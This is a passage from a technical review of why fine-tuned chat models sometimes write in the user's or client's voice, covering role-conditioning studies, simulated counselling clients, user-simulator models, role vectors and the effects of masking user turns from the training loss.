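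The rival reading is the better explanation if the threads were unlabelled and most repliers did not write about their own troubles, but nobody has published whether either was the case. In the invented figures for the forum without labels, the first poster carrying on accounts for 0.32 of the total 0.68, or nearly half of the distressed output. If only 10 replies in 100 open with distress, instead of 60, the total falls to 0.38 and the first poster accounts for 84% of it.

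The original training files would answer most of this question, since they would show whether anything separated the asker from the repliers and how often the repliers complained. If the old model still exists, the team could sample a few hundred replies and check how many address the asker. They could also let the model keep writing. If it is continuing the asker's opening post, it should finish the post and then write someone's answer to it. If the old model is gone, another team could train one model on labelled threads and another on the same threads without labels. If the labelled version rarely complains, the old model was continuing the post.

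Depression scores from other Reddit-trained chatbots are only weak evidence that a model learns to answer in the client's voice. In *Mental Health Assessment for the Chatbots*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave four of them a standard depression questionnaire, 50 times each. The questions contained no complaint for a chatbot to continue, yet the average scores ranged from 14.1 to 18.6 out of 27, which in a person would indicate moderate to moderately severe depression. However, the prompt listed four possible answers to each of the nine questions, worth 0 to 3 points, and a chatbot that chose among them at random would average 13.5.

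Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, trained three small models on 3,118 Reddit posts after GPT-4.1 had merged the comments on each post into a single supportive reply. For one model, the share of its recommendations that matched those in similar threads rose from 30% to 47%. They did not measure whether the models described troubles of their own. Training the same models on the unmerged comments, with the same labels, and checking both versions for such descriptions would supply the missing comparison and show how much of the distress comes from the people who reply.

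## Can a model be told which speaker to be?

A developer can give a model a role by using the chat template to open the assistant's turn, naming and describing a character in the prompt, or instructing the model to answer as the client. These are forms of role-conditioning, which makes the output depend on a stated role. They work well if training has already associated the role with a way of speaking. Otherwise the model may imitate the role poorly or switch to another, and a longer description of the role doesn't always help.

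### A name and a description

The chatbot that called itself "just a poor hunter" while playing a kitchen helper had been given a written description of its role. The example comes from *Am I Me or You?*, in which researchers at Facebook fine-tuned BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 8,500 dialogues from a fantasy role-playing game. The model's input included the conversation, both characters' names, and descriptions of its own character and the setting.

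People then held about 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked every reply that showed a mistaken identity. The standard version made this mistake in 6.45% of its replies, and at least once in 35.1% of its conversations. Human players made it in 1.34% of replies and 5% of conversations.

The standard version could read only the last 128 tokens, so the description of its character dropped out of its input after a few exchanges. That looks like an obvious cause. But a version that could read 1,024 tokens, enough to hold every dialogue in full, did no better, with mistakes in 7.35% of replies. The researchers then tried five remedies, some of them on both versions:

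| Version | Tokens it can read | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Standard | 1,024 | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Re-ranking | 128 | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Re-ranking | 1,024 | 4.81% | 24.5% |
| PACER | 128 | 4.27% | 33.7% |
| PACER | 1,024 | 7.13% | 36.0% |
| Unlikelihood, worst token only | 128 | 7.13% | 39.4% |
| Unlikelihood, all wrong tokens | 128 | 10.51% | 43.0% |
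| Joint speaker recognition | 1,024 | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Extra attention to the profile | 128 | 4.82% | 28.4% |
| Extra attention to the profile | 1,024 | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Extra attention and re-ranking | 128 | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| Extra attention and re-ranking | 1,024 | 3.60% | 21.9% |

Re-ranking, PACER and unlikelihood training all rely on a second model, a classifier that reads the setting, some of the conversation and a new line, then picks the character most likely to have said that line. Given the whole earlier conversation, it picked the right character from 427 candidates 89% of the time. One version can also judge unfinished sentences. In a scene between a sea witch and a mermaid, it gave a 55% chance that the sea witch was speaking after "Hey there". When the next word was "Mermaid!", this rose to 99.8%, since a mermaid is unlikely to greet herself. When the greeting named the sea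 witch instead, the classifier switched to the mermaid just as quickly.

In re-ranking, BlenderBot drafts several replies and the software sends the one that the classifier rates most in character. This helps only if at least one draft is right, and BlenderBot's drafts were often nearly identical. To get more variety, the researchers also tried a more random way of drafting. The classifier then rated 97% of the chosen replies as in character, compared with 93% of human players' replies. But people found a mistaken identity in 8.68% of the chosen replies, more than in the standard version, so a developer who relied on the classifier's score would have picked the worse chatbot.

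PACER (short for "partial and complete efficient re-ranking") uses the classifier while BlenderBot is generating a reply. At about one token position in twenty, it re-scores the ten most likely next tokens by whether they would keep the reply in character. It also re-ranks the finished drafts. This adds about 20% to the computation, whereas re-scoring at every position would multiply it by more than eleven. PACER reduced mistakes in the 128-token version but hardly at all in the 1,024-token one, for reasons that are unclear.

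Unlikelihood training changes the model's weights instead. It lowers the probability *p* that the model gives a wrong token, using a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), which grows with *p*. During fine-tuning, the model wrote some of the replies. If the classifier assigned a reply to the wrong character, the program penalised the tokens that had suggested that character. Mistakes became more frequent. The researchers suspect that too many other tokens lead to the same mistake. Penalising "hunter" after "I'm just a poor", for example, would do little to stop the helper from calling itself a trapper.

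The joint objective trained BlenderBot to write replies and recognise speakers at the same time. It could identify the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time, yet 10% of its replies and nearly half of its conversations showed a mistaken identity. So a network can contain information about who is speaking without using it to choose its words, and teaching a model more about roles may not stop it from swapping them.

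The most successful single remedy changed the model's attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. When the researchers plotted attention for one reply, the standard model had put most of it on words that the input and the reply had in common, and almost none on the characters' names. They added a step that applies attention again to the profile alone, meaning the names and descriptions without the conversation. The classifier's score for the 1,024-token version stayed at 88% when the extra step also covered the conversation, but rose to 92% when it covered only the profile. The partner's words seem to have drawn attention away from the description of the model's own character.

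Extra attention and re-ranking together cut mistakes by about 65%, to 2.23% of replies. (The paper gives 2.38% in one passage, which would make the reduction 63%.) One conversation in seven still contained a mistake.

With only about 100 conversations per version, two figures in the last column must differ by about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the combined remedy clearly worked. Neither joint speaker recognition nor the longer context helped, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

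"Mistaken identity" also covers more than role swaps. The researchers sorted a sample of the standard version's mistakes, and in 58% of them the model treated its partner as the model's own character. A kitchen helper might greet the hunter as "helper", for example. The model never claimed to be its partner in that sample, although the hunter and thief examples show that such claims did occur. The rate of role swaps was therefore probably well below 6.45%.

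### Training a model to be the user

BlenderBot had to play hundreds of characters and infer from its input which one to play. A model trained for a single role has an easier task, even if the role is unusual. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to play the person who types questions to ChatGPT. They used 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. Transcripts like these can also train an assistant, but these models learned to produce the users' messages instead of the replies. The models are called UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b because they have one and eight billion parameters.

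A conversation with *K* messages from the user becomes *K* + 1 training samples. Let *z* be the user's intent, $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the user's messages and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the assistant's replies. The samples are then

$$z \to u_1,\qquad z,u_1,a_1 \to u_2,\qquad \dots,\qquad z,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_K,a_K \to \text{end}$$

The invented exchange about the brother who moved out has two messages from the client, so it would give three samples. In the first, the model would learn to write "I feel low all the time" from the intent alone. In the second, it would learn to write the line about March from the intent, the client's first message and the helper's question. In the third, it would learn to stop after the helper's second question.

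The intent is included because users come to a chatbot wanting something. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote each intent by reading the conversation and summarising the user's goal in general terms. Without an intent, nobody could direct the trained model towards a task. When the intent was fully detailed, the model just repeated it.

The last sample teaches the model to produce a special end-of-conversation token. People usually leave a chat without announcing it, and training a model as an assistant does little to teach it when a user would leave. Naous and colleagues compared the models' endings with those of real users, using a score out of 100 that falls when a model stops too early or carries on too long. UserLM-8b scored 63.54, and GPT-4o, instructed to play a user, scored 1.38.

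They also tested whether the models would stay in the user's role under pressure. In each of 2,000 trials, the user asks a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved, with "beast" among the choices. The assistant, whose lines GPT-4o wrote, says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model under test then writes the user's next message. If that message names one or two of the choices, the model fails, because it has started doing the assistant's job of answering.

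| Model playing the user | How it got the role | Stayed in role |
|---|---|---|
| USP-8b (another team's model) | training on users' messages | 98.05% |
| UserLM-8b | training on users' messages | 93.95% |
| UserLM-1b | training on users' messages | 91.30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | instruction | 80.20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | instruction | 77.55% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | instruction | 63.25% |
| GPT-4o | instruction | 38.85% |

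Every model trained for the role did better than every model that was only instructed to play it, even though the researchers had tried several prompts and kept the best. In each pair of instructed models, the larger one did worse. GPT-4o, which is a better assistant than GPT-4o-mini, was also much more likely to answer like an assistant.

The test is somewhat harsh on the instructed models. The assistant has pleaded with the user for an answer, and a real user who could guess it might write "beast, maybe?" and still be acting as a user. Naous and colleagues give no human score for comparison, so we can't tell whether 94% is closer to real behaviour than 80%. A score of 39% is harder to excuse, because a user who knows the answer three times out of five has little reason to ask.

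UserLM was trained from base models. Naous and colleagues also trained versions from instruction-tuned models, and these predicted real users' messages less well. At eight billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version scored 56.96 for ending conversations, while the base version scored 63.54. On a detector of AI-written text, where higher scores mean more human-like writing, the instruction-tuned version scored 56.54 out of 100, the base version 80.21 and real users 90.15. The researchers suggest that assistant training, which often uses machine-written text, moves a model further from the way users write. A base model is trained mostly on human text and isn't biased toward either speaker.

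The starting point hardly affected results on the role test. The eight-billion-parameter version that began as an assistant did slightly better, at 95.45%. Training on users' messages stopped a former assistant from answering its own questions, but it still wrote like an assistant.

### Simulated clients that behave like helpers

Student counsellors often practise with each other or with actors, and several teams have built language models to play the client instead. These models have the opposite problem to Therabot's, since they have to sound like someone in trouble when their training makes them more likely to sound like the helper.

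Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, tested VirCo, a virtual client for German-speaking students. The model behind it, Vicuna-13B, had a written description of a persona, such as a woman who has just given up cannabis while her husband still smokes it. The 164 test cases each consisted of a conversation so far and a new message from the counsellor:

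- 65 cases asked about the persona, including details that the description left out.
- 45 cases repeated an earlier question or referred back to an earlier answer.
- 54 cases were messages that no client would expect. The counsellor might ask for the longest river in the world, recommend locking a son in his room until he tells the truth, or add "and true is true" over and over to the end of a question.

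Three human raters found between 80% and 90% of the replies fully consistent with the persona, and rated only 1% to 9% as something the person would definitely not write. GPT-4 put 24% in that last category. Rudolph and colleagues read its reasons and found that it had mostly marked the client down for the counsellor's bad behaviour. The human raters often disagreed about which replies were poor, so the figures are approximate. Each case also tested only one reply, so the results don't show how well the client would stay consistent with the persona over a whole session.

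One reply shows what such a test can miss. A counsellor told the client to get out of the chat if the counselling didn't help, and the client wrote, "Okay, thanks for the help." All the raters complained that this lacked emotion. The reply doesn't contradict anything in a persona description, but it sounds much more like a chatbot ending a customer-service call than a desperate person who has just been insulted.

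Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, measured this kind of politeness. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the profiles of 86 clients from recorded sessions, and had it play them with another copy of the model as the counsellor. Even the most realistic of the clients that relied on a prompt alone found a motive to change within 20 turns in 94% of sessions, compared with 48% in the recordings. On average it took about 10 turns, and the recorded clients took nearly 28. (The recordings are demonstration videos with actors, so the comparison is between a model playing a client and a person playing one. The counsellors differed as well, which could account for part of the gap.)

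The researchers then varied the instruction, setting the client's receptiveness to the counsellor at 1, 3 or 5 on a five-point scale. Experts who didn't rely on the setting rated the resulting sessions, and the prompted client scored 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0 respectively. It was about as agreeable when instructed to be a stubborn client as when instructed to be an easy one. The test included only four clients, but it showed little sign that the instruction had any effect.

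Yang and colleagues got better results by taking decisions away from the model. Their software tracks whether the client is ready to change, and lets the client move on only when the counsellor mentions the client's own motive. It also draws the client's next action, such as denying or hesitating, partly according to how often recorded clients did the same at that stage. With this system, the three receptivity settings produced ratings of 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3.

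For a fuller description of what gives an artificial client away, there is the rating guide in Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026), *PATIENTACT*. It asks raters with a background in psychology to mark a simulated client down for signs such as these:

- The client pours out a whole life history and deep feelings in the first few turns.
- The client agrees with everything, or says "I guess" and then gives in.
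- The client's tone stays the same whatever the therapist says, or changes for no reason.
- The client uses clinical terms and polished, textbook-like sentences.
- The client describes experiences from a distance, as if they had happened to someone else.

Most of these behaviors would be normal, or even welcome, in an assistant's answer, because a good assistant gives complete information at once, goes along with what the other person wants and writes clearly. None of them is a role swap, because the model still presents the client's troubles as its own. It uses the facts of the client's life given in the prompt but still responds in the manner of an assistant.

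Sometimes the model goes further and does some of the helper's work. Sabour and colleagues ran four simulators on the same case, an elderly woman who showed signs of depression after criticism at work and was in ongoing conflict with her partner. By the seventh turn, the client simulated by an earlier system, Patient-ψ, was proposing her own treatment, speaking up just once about something small. The client simulated by the researchers' own system, PatientAct, was still asking whether they had to go into that right now.

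PatientAct gives each painful memory a trust threshold. The client's trust in the therapist starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and rises or falls with each thing the therapist says. Until trust reaches a memory's threshold, the software withholds that memory from the model, and the client may dodge the subject. Raters gave PatientAct 4.15 out of 5 for realistic behaviour, while the three other systems scored between 2.83 and 3.52.

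When the researchers put the whole profile into the prompt instead, the rating for how convincingly the client resisted fell from 3.82 to 2.78. The prompt still included instructions on how to react and behave, but it now also contained everything the client was meant to hide. A developer therefore gets a more guarded client by withholding the secrets from the model than by instructing it not to reveal them.

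Yang and colleagues' system scored lowest for realism, at 2.83, even though their own experts had found it more realistic than the prompted clients. Their system is designed for a counsellor who works towards a change of habit, but the therapist in Sabour's experiment was instructed not to push for a resolution, so the client ran out of things to say and filled the last turns with thanks and goodbyes. Rules that compensate for an assistant's habits in one kind of therapy may not suit another.

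Agreeable clients also change what students practise. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) reports that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing clients. The counsellors responded mostly by reflecting facts back, whereas they had to do more to guide the conversation with human role-players.

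### What the label selects

All these simulated clients had a description or an instruction to follow. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested the label alone. They let 11 open models answer a question, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and had the models continue. In *Magpie*, the same method gets Llama 3 to write a user's follow-up question, so it might also work with other models.

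It mostly didn't. When the software always chose the most likely token, only 2% to 4% of the continuations in each family of models were plausible follow-ups. The failures differed between families:

- Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question in 79% of cases.
- The gpt-oss models repeated or paraphrased the assistant's answer in 70%.
- GLM-4.7 wrote plans for answering, as an assistant would, in 43%.

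The test questions explain part of this. Most were maths problems, exam questions or writing tasks, and a real user who gets a correct answer to a maths problem often has nothing to add. The scoring also counted an unrelated question as a failure, although users often ask those. On medical conversations, where follow-up questions are natural, even a small Qwen model wrote a plausible one 37% of the time. Repeating the original question word for word is still a failure, though, because no real user responds to an answer that way.

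Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training on single exchanges may be responsible. In such data, only an opening question follows the user's marker. A model that has learned this pattern well will write an opening question whenever the marker appears, and the most likely one is the question already in its context. Many developers also leave the user's words out of the loss, which would give a model even less training in writing them. On this account, the marker works as the model was trained to use it, selecting the start of a conversation because the training data contains no other kind of user text.

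Some models could still produce a user's reply, but the user label by itself rarely made one the most likely text. When the software sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, one Qwen model's rate of plausible follow-ups on maths problems rose from 0% to 22%. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer also raised the rate for some models. GLM-4.7 went from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer."

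Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's voice inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real chats and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections concern the same chat, so subtracting one from the other should cancel out the topic and leave mainly the role. If *h* stands for the numbers inside one layer of the network as a reflection begins, and *D* for the set of chats, the "user role vector" is the average difference:

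$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

The researchers then added this vector to the network's internal numbers while it wrote requests to an assistant. The requests scored 1.51 out of 5 for resembling real users' style without the vector and up to 3.76 with it, which was higher than when the researchers instructed the model to write like a user. One long, formal request for help with furniture became "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture." The vector also pointed away from most of the traits typical of an assistant, such as being cooperative and accommodating, which fits the idea that the two roles compete.

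But the vector makes the model imitate a generic user rather than a particular one. In one test, the model played a student talking to a maths tutor. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, while the model did so in 39% without the vector and 57% with the vector applied strongly. Applying it strongly also raised the model's rate of mistakes to more than twice that of real students. When the prompt also contained a profile of an individual student, applying the vector strongly made the model less like that student. A detailed profile on its own improved the overall resemblance far more than the vector did, from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. Descriptions therefore work, especially if they cover how a person writes and behaves instead of just naming a role.

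An instruction-tuned model already writes as a helper after the assistant label, which gives developers of therapy chatbots an advantage over those who simulate clients. Fine-tuning can undo this. If a developer puts the assistant label in front of forum replies from people who are themselves depressed, the model will learn to write like a depressed person after that label, and an instruction to be supportive will have to counteract that training.

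## Does leaving the client's words out of the training loss help?

Without loss masking, a model is trained to predict the client's lines as well as the helper's, even when role labels mark who is speaking. Loss masking keeps the client's lines in the context but leaves them out of the loss. In experiments, masking has had small effects on output quality, some good and some bad. No published experiment seems to have measured whether it makes a model speak as the client less often.

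Teaching materials present masking users' words as the normal way to fine-tune. Argonne National Laboratory's lecture slides *llm post training* (2026) list it among the differences between fine-tuning and the earlier training on web text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: predicting users' questions wastes training and can lead a model to memorise them. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes training on whole chat transcripts as by far the most common mistake Marks sees in alignment experiments.

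### Three versions of the loss

The masked loss gives each token a number $m_t$, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position *t*, including the client's. If every $m_t$ is 1, this is the plain loss. A developer can also count all of the helper's turns in the loss, or only the last one.

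In a transcript of 100 tokens, not counting the markers, the client might write three turns of 30, 25 and 15 tokens, and the helper might reply to them with 12, 8 and 10.

| Loss covers | Client tokens counted | Helper tokens counted | Client's share | Weight of each counted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1/100 |
| All helper turns | 0 | 30 | 0% | 1/30 |
| Final helper turn | 0 | 10 | 0% | 1/10 |

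The client's words make up 70% of the tokens. If they are also harder to predict, with an average penalty of 3 per token against 2 for the helper's, they account for 78% of the total penalty (210 out of 270 for every 100 tokens).

As a side effect, masking the client more than triples the weight of each helper token (last column), because the formula divides by a smaller number. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original divisor. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) does this when masking selected sentences, so the remaining tokens keep their original weight.

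Counting only the final turn discards two thirds of the helper's words in this example. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The developers trained one version of Mellum 2 on every assistant turn. They trained the other, which writes out its reasoning before answering, only on the final turn. For the second version, they turned each conversation into up to five samples, each ending at a different assistant turn. The 100-token transcript would give three samples, with 12, 8 and 10 counted tokens.

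Reasoning models probably need to be trained on only the last assistant message in a conversation, because chat templates often delete the reasoning from earlier turns. XTuner, another training library, does this for one model. According to the *Chat Template Description* in its manual, it removes the reasoning from every assistant message but the last and computes the loss only on that last message. Training on the earlier messages would teach the model to answer without reasoning first.

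A developer can also choose a loss between the plain and the masked one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* proposes separate weights for the prompt and the response, which the usual mask sets to 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1 on the client's words and 1 on the helper's, the client would supply 7 of the 37 units in the example, or 19%. The paper argues that a model trained with no weight on prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses can make it overfit to common phrases.

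### When the mask should matter

If each turn is labelled with the correct speaker, leaving the client's words out of the loss should in theory make no difference to how the model answers. The best prediction in any context depends only on what follows that context in the training data. The words after the assistant's marker are always the helper's, so the same probabilities minimise the loss there, with or without the client's words. Training on the client's words affects what the model writes after the user's marker, where a deployed chatbot never has to write.

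This argument assumes that the model can learn every context equally well. But a real model uses the same weights to predict both speakers, and fine-tuning is short. Training on the client's words could make the model worse at predicting the helper's, or it could help the model interpret what clients mean. Many developers also train only a small add-on to the network, which has less capacity to learn both tasks.

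Without labels, the mask should matter much more. In the earlier invented therapy transcript, the plain loss gave a 32% chance of a distressed reply, because the client often carried on speaking. Masking the client's words removes those continuations from the loss and leaves only the therapist's, so the chance should fall close to zero. But the developer has to know who wrote each line to build the mask, and could use that knowledge to add labels.

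### What the mask leaves in place

*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* points out that text masked from the training loss stays in the context, so later text depends on it just as it would without masking. A helper needs this dependence to respond to what the client wrote, but it also means that masking the client's words does not stop a model from echoing them.

Helper turns that sound like a client also stay in the loss, such as the forum replies in which people wrote about their own distress. Masking reduces only the influence of the client's share of the text, and that share had a small effect in the earlier invented figures.

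Good helpers also repeat what their clients say. A counsellor might write, "You feel that nothing will get better," and the training loss includes that sentence. One contributor to the discussion under Marks's post asks whether a model could learn to write like a user because assistants often quote the request they are answering. Nobody there had an answer. A counsellor usually changes the client's "I" to "you", which should help a model tell the speakers apart, but a direct quotation keeps the "I".

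Wrong labels are more harmful because the mask then removes the wrong speaker's words from the loss. Suppose a transcription program swaps the labels in the last exchange of the 100-token transcript, so that the client's 15 tokens are labeled as the assistant's and the helper's 10 as the user's. The mask keeps 35 tokens in the loss, and 15 of them (43%) are the client's. The model learns to write those 15 tokens as the assistant and gets no training on the helper's answer in that exchange.

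The trained model also keeps the base model's ability to write as a client. Training with the mask gives it no further practice at this, but the loss doesn't penalise the ability either.

### How masks go wrong in practice

A developer may believe that the client's words are masked out of the loss when they are not. *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for a fine-tuning tool in the open software library TRL, explains that the tool trains on every speaker's words if conversations are stored as lists of messages, unless the developer turns on assistant-only loss. If the same data are stored as pairs of prompts and completions, the tool counts only the completions by default. The file format can therefore determine whether a model learns to write the client's lines. In a newer version, according to Hugging Face, the tool also trains on all the text if the developer converts it into tokens beforehand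 and supplies no mask.

TRL finds the helper's words using a pair of hidden markers in the chat template, which some templates lack. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists 19 models and model families for which the library can supply a corrected template. For any other model, the developer has to check whether the template has the markers. Older versions of TRL searched the text for a phrase that opened the helper's turn. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the example of a heading containing the word "Answer". For conversations, the developer also had to supply the phrase that opened the client's turn. This search can easily fail if the template spells or spaces the phrase differently.

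Training software does not always let developers leave the users' words out of the loss. In a forum thread titled *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a developer who wanted to train a Qwen model on text alone got an error because the model could also handle images. The error message included an instruction to switch assistant-only loss off. Following that instruction would have meant training the model on the users' words too.

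When the chatbot is in use, the software writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model doesn't need to learn to write it. NVIDIA's *formatting utils* describes a function that picks out such markers by comparing the training text with what the template would produce. If a turn contains only part of the template's text, the function picks out none of it.

The model has to write the end marker itself, so if the mask leaves that marker out of the loss, the model may never learn to stop and may continue into the client's next line. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), on a small model for the Ugandan language Luganda, includes the end marker in the loss along with the assistant's words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains a simulated user, so it includes the end marker along with only the users' words.

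Long transcripts raise a different problem because TRL, by default, keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each text. At normal speaking speed, that covers the first few minutes of a therapy session, when the therapist may have done little except ask questions. If the loss covers only the final helper turn, the cut removes that turn and the masked formula divides zero by zero. *Pearl-Chat* prevents this by keeping the divisor at 1 or above, so the sample has a loss of zero and the model learns nothing from it.

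Software can also merge turns. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes this problem in training agents that call other programs. If the software joins the whole conversation before converting it into tokens, the training program can no longer distinguish the assistant's tokens from the other program's output. In a counselling transcript, a missed change of speaker could similarly turn "When did that start? In March, after my brother moved out" into a single assistant turn, and the loss would then cover the client's answer.

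A developer can catch most of these errors by converting the counted tokens of a few samples back into text and reading them. For the 100-token transcript, the decoded text should contain the helper's three replies, each followed by a closing marker, and nothing from the client.

### Experiments with and without the mask

Wang, Ivison and colleagues masked the user's turns when they trained the Tülu assistants (*How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023). Shi, Yang and colleagues tested whether such masking helps (*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, once with the usual mask and once with a loss over both instructions and answers. The second version still left labels and other fixed parts of the template out of the loss. They compared the models on 18 language, reasoning and safety tasks, and on open-ended tests including AlpacaEval 1.0,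 which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Training set | Examples | 18 tasks, masked | 18 tasks, instructions included | AlpacaEval, masked | AlpacaEval, instructions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.79 | 49.60 | 33.06% | 32.94% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.58 | 48.95 | 13.42% | 15.11% |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 45.29 | 47.47 | 16.29% | 19.52% |
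| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.54 | 48.00 | 21.54% | 30.77% |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.21 | 48.70 | 5.12% | 10.10% |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.18 | 47.84 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 48.28 | 49.15 | 36.20% | 44.15% |

Training on the instructions as well as the responses raised the average score on the 18 tasks for all seven datasets and the AlpacaEval score for six. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, it raised the score for five datasets and lowered it for two.

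The base model scored 49.32 on the 18 tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the masked loss lowered that score every time, and including the instructions in the loss raised it only with LIMA. Most of the advantage of including them therefore came from preserving more of the model's existing ability.

Shi and colleagues found that training on the instructions as well as the answers helped most with long instructions and short answers, and with few training examples. They attribute this to overfitting. A model trained only on a small number of short answers soon memorises them, while including the instructions gives it more varied text to predict. On LIMA, the model trained on both had a slightly higher loss than the answers-only model on the answers it had seen (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). Its replies to training prompts also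 resembled the training answers less.

Counselling transcripts often fit this description, including the small set of sessions with dementia caregivers that Wang, Williams and colleagues used. A model trained only on the therapists' short replies could quickly overfit to replies like "mm-hmm". So it may help to keep the client's words in the loss when they outnumber the helper's. But Shi and colleagues tested instructions and questions, and did not examine whether any model began to write like the person asking.

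Another result against masking is much weaker. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 maths problems in nine African languages. They tested it on 250 questions in each of seven languages:

| Language | Masked | Problems included in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| Igbo | 23.6 | 22.0 |
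| Hausa | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Swahili | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Zulu | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| English | 69.2 | 65.6 |
| French | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| Average | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The averages differ by only 12 questions out of 1,750, and the masked model did better in four of the seven languages. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that predicting the problems helps a model learn languages it has seldom seen. This is plausible, since the masked model did worse in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu but better in English and French, which were not in the fine-tuning data. But with 250 questions in each language, even the six-point gap in Yoruba could be chance.

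Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026), in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, come closer to the question of who is speaking. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film dialogue to play characters with written biographies. One version trained on the whole text, including the biographies. The other trained only on the character's final turn. Pairs of characters then held 4,375 conversations, with both biographies visible to both speakers. The researchers counted the conversations in which a speaker used at least one rare word from a biography. The two speakers are A and B here:

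| Where the rare word came from and who used it | Whole text | Final turn only |
|---|---|---|
| A's biography, used by A | 2.95% | 2.65% |
| B's biography, used by A | 1.35% | 1.69% |
| A's biography, used by B | 2.63% | 1.90% |

With the mask, A borrowed from B's biography in 74 conversations instead of 59, an increase that could be due to chance. B borrowed from A's in 83 instead of 115, a decrease that is harder to attribute to chance. In total, there were 157 cases with the mask and 174 without. In 2,500 conversations between characters from unrelated stories, A's borrowing again rose with the mask, from 10 conversations to 29, while B's fell from 53 to 37. These results don't clearly show that the mask makes a speaker more or less likely to take material from its partner.

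Fine-tuning itself had a much larger effect than the mask. Before fine-tuning, the model used rare words from its own character's biography in 42% of conversations. Both fine-tuned versions did so less often than the original film dialogue, where the figure was about 6%. The mask also made A slightly harder to identify. Another model, given only A's lines and three biographies to choose from, picked the right one 67% of the time with the mask and 71% without.

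A shared rare word is also not necessarily a role swap, since A can ask about bowling without claiming to own B's bowling alley. Occhipinti and colleagues tested one model with one random starting point. In their masked version, the loss counted only final turns, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the loss counted every helper turn.

### Nobody has counted role swaps

The closest thing to direct evidence is an anecdote in the discussion of Marks's post. In 2021, a contributor's friend trained a customer service model without a mask. During a demo for a potential customer, it made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment, which the friend eventually worked out a user had once said to the model. The contributor doesn't mention whether the training text had role labels, and the friend apparently did not retrain the model with a mask to see if the problem stopped. Marks was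 mainly concerned about research, and would be mildly surprised if missing masks often caused odd behaviour in commercial chatbots.

The missing experiment would take fairly few resources. A researcher could train one base model on one set of counselling transcripts with each of the three losses, with and without role labels. Each of the six versions would need several training runs because results vary by chance. The experiment would also need masked versions that keep the original divisor. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra weight on the helper's words rather than from leaving out the client's.

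Every version would then answer the same messages. These should include complaints, neutral questions, and messages that sound like a therapist, which would expose reversed labels. Raters who did not know which version wrote a reply would mark whether it spoke as the client and whether it continued into the client's next turn. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* took a similar measurement, using a language model to judge how often replies to 1,000 prompts came from a character in the user's story. An extra round of preference training, in which the model learned to favour replies in an assistant's voice, substantially reduced the problem, but the paper did not compare masks.

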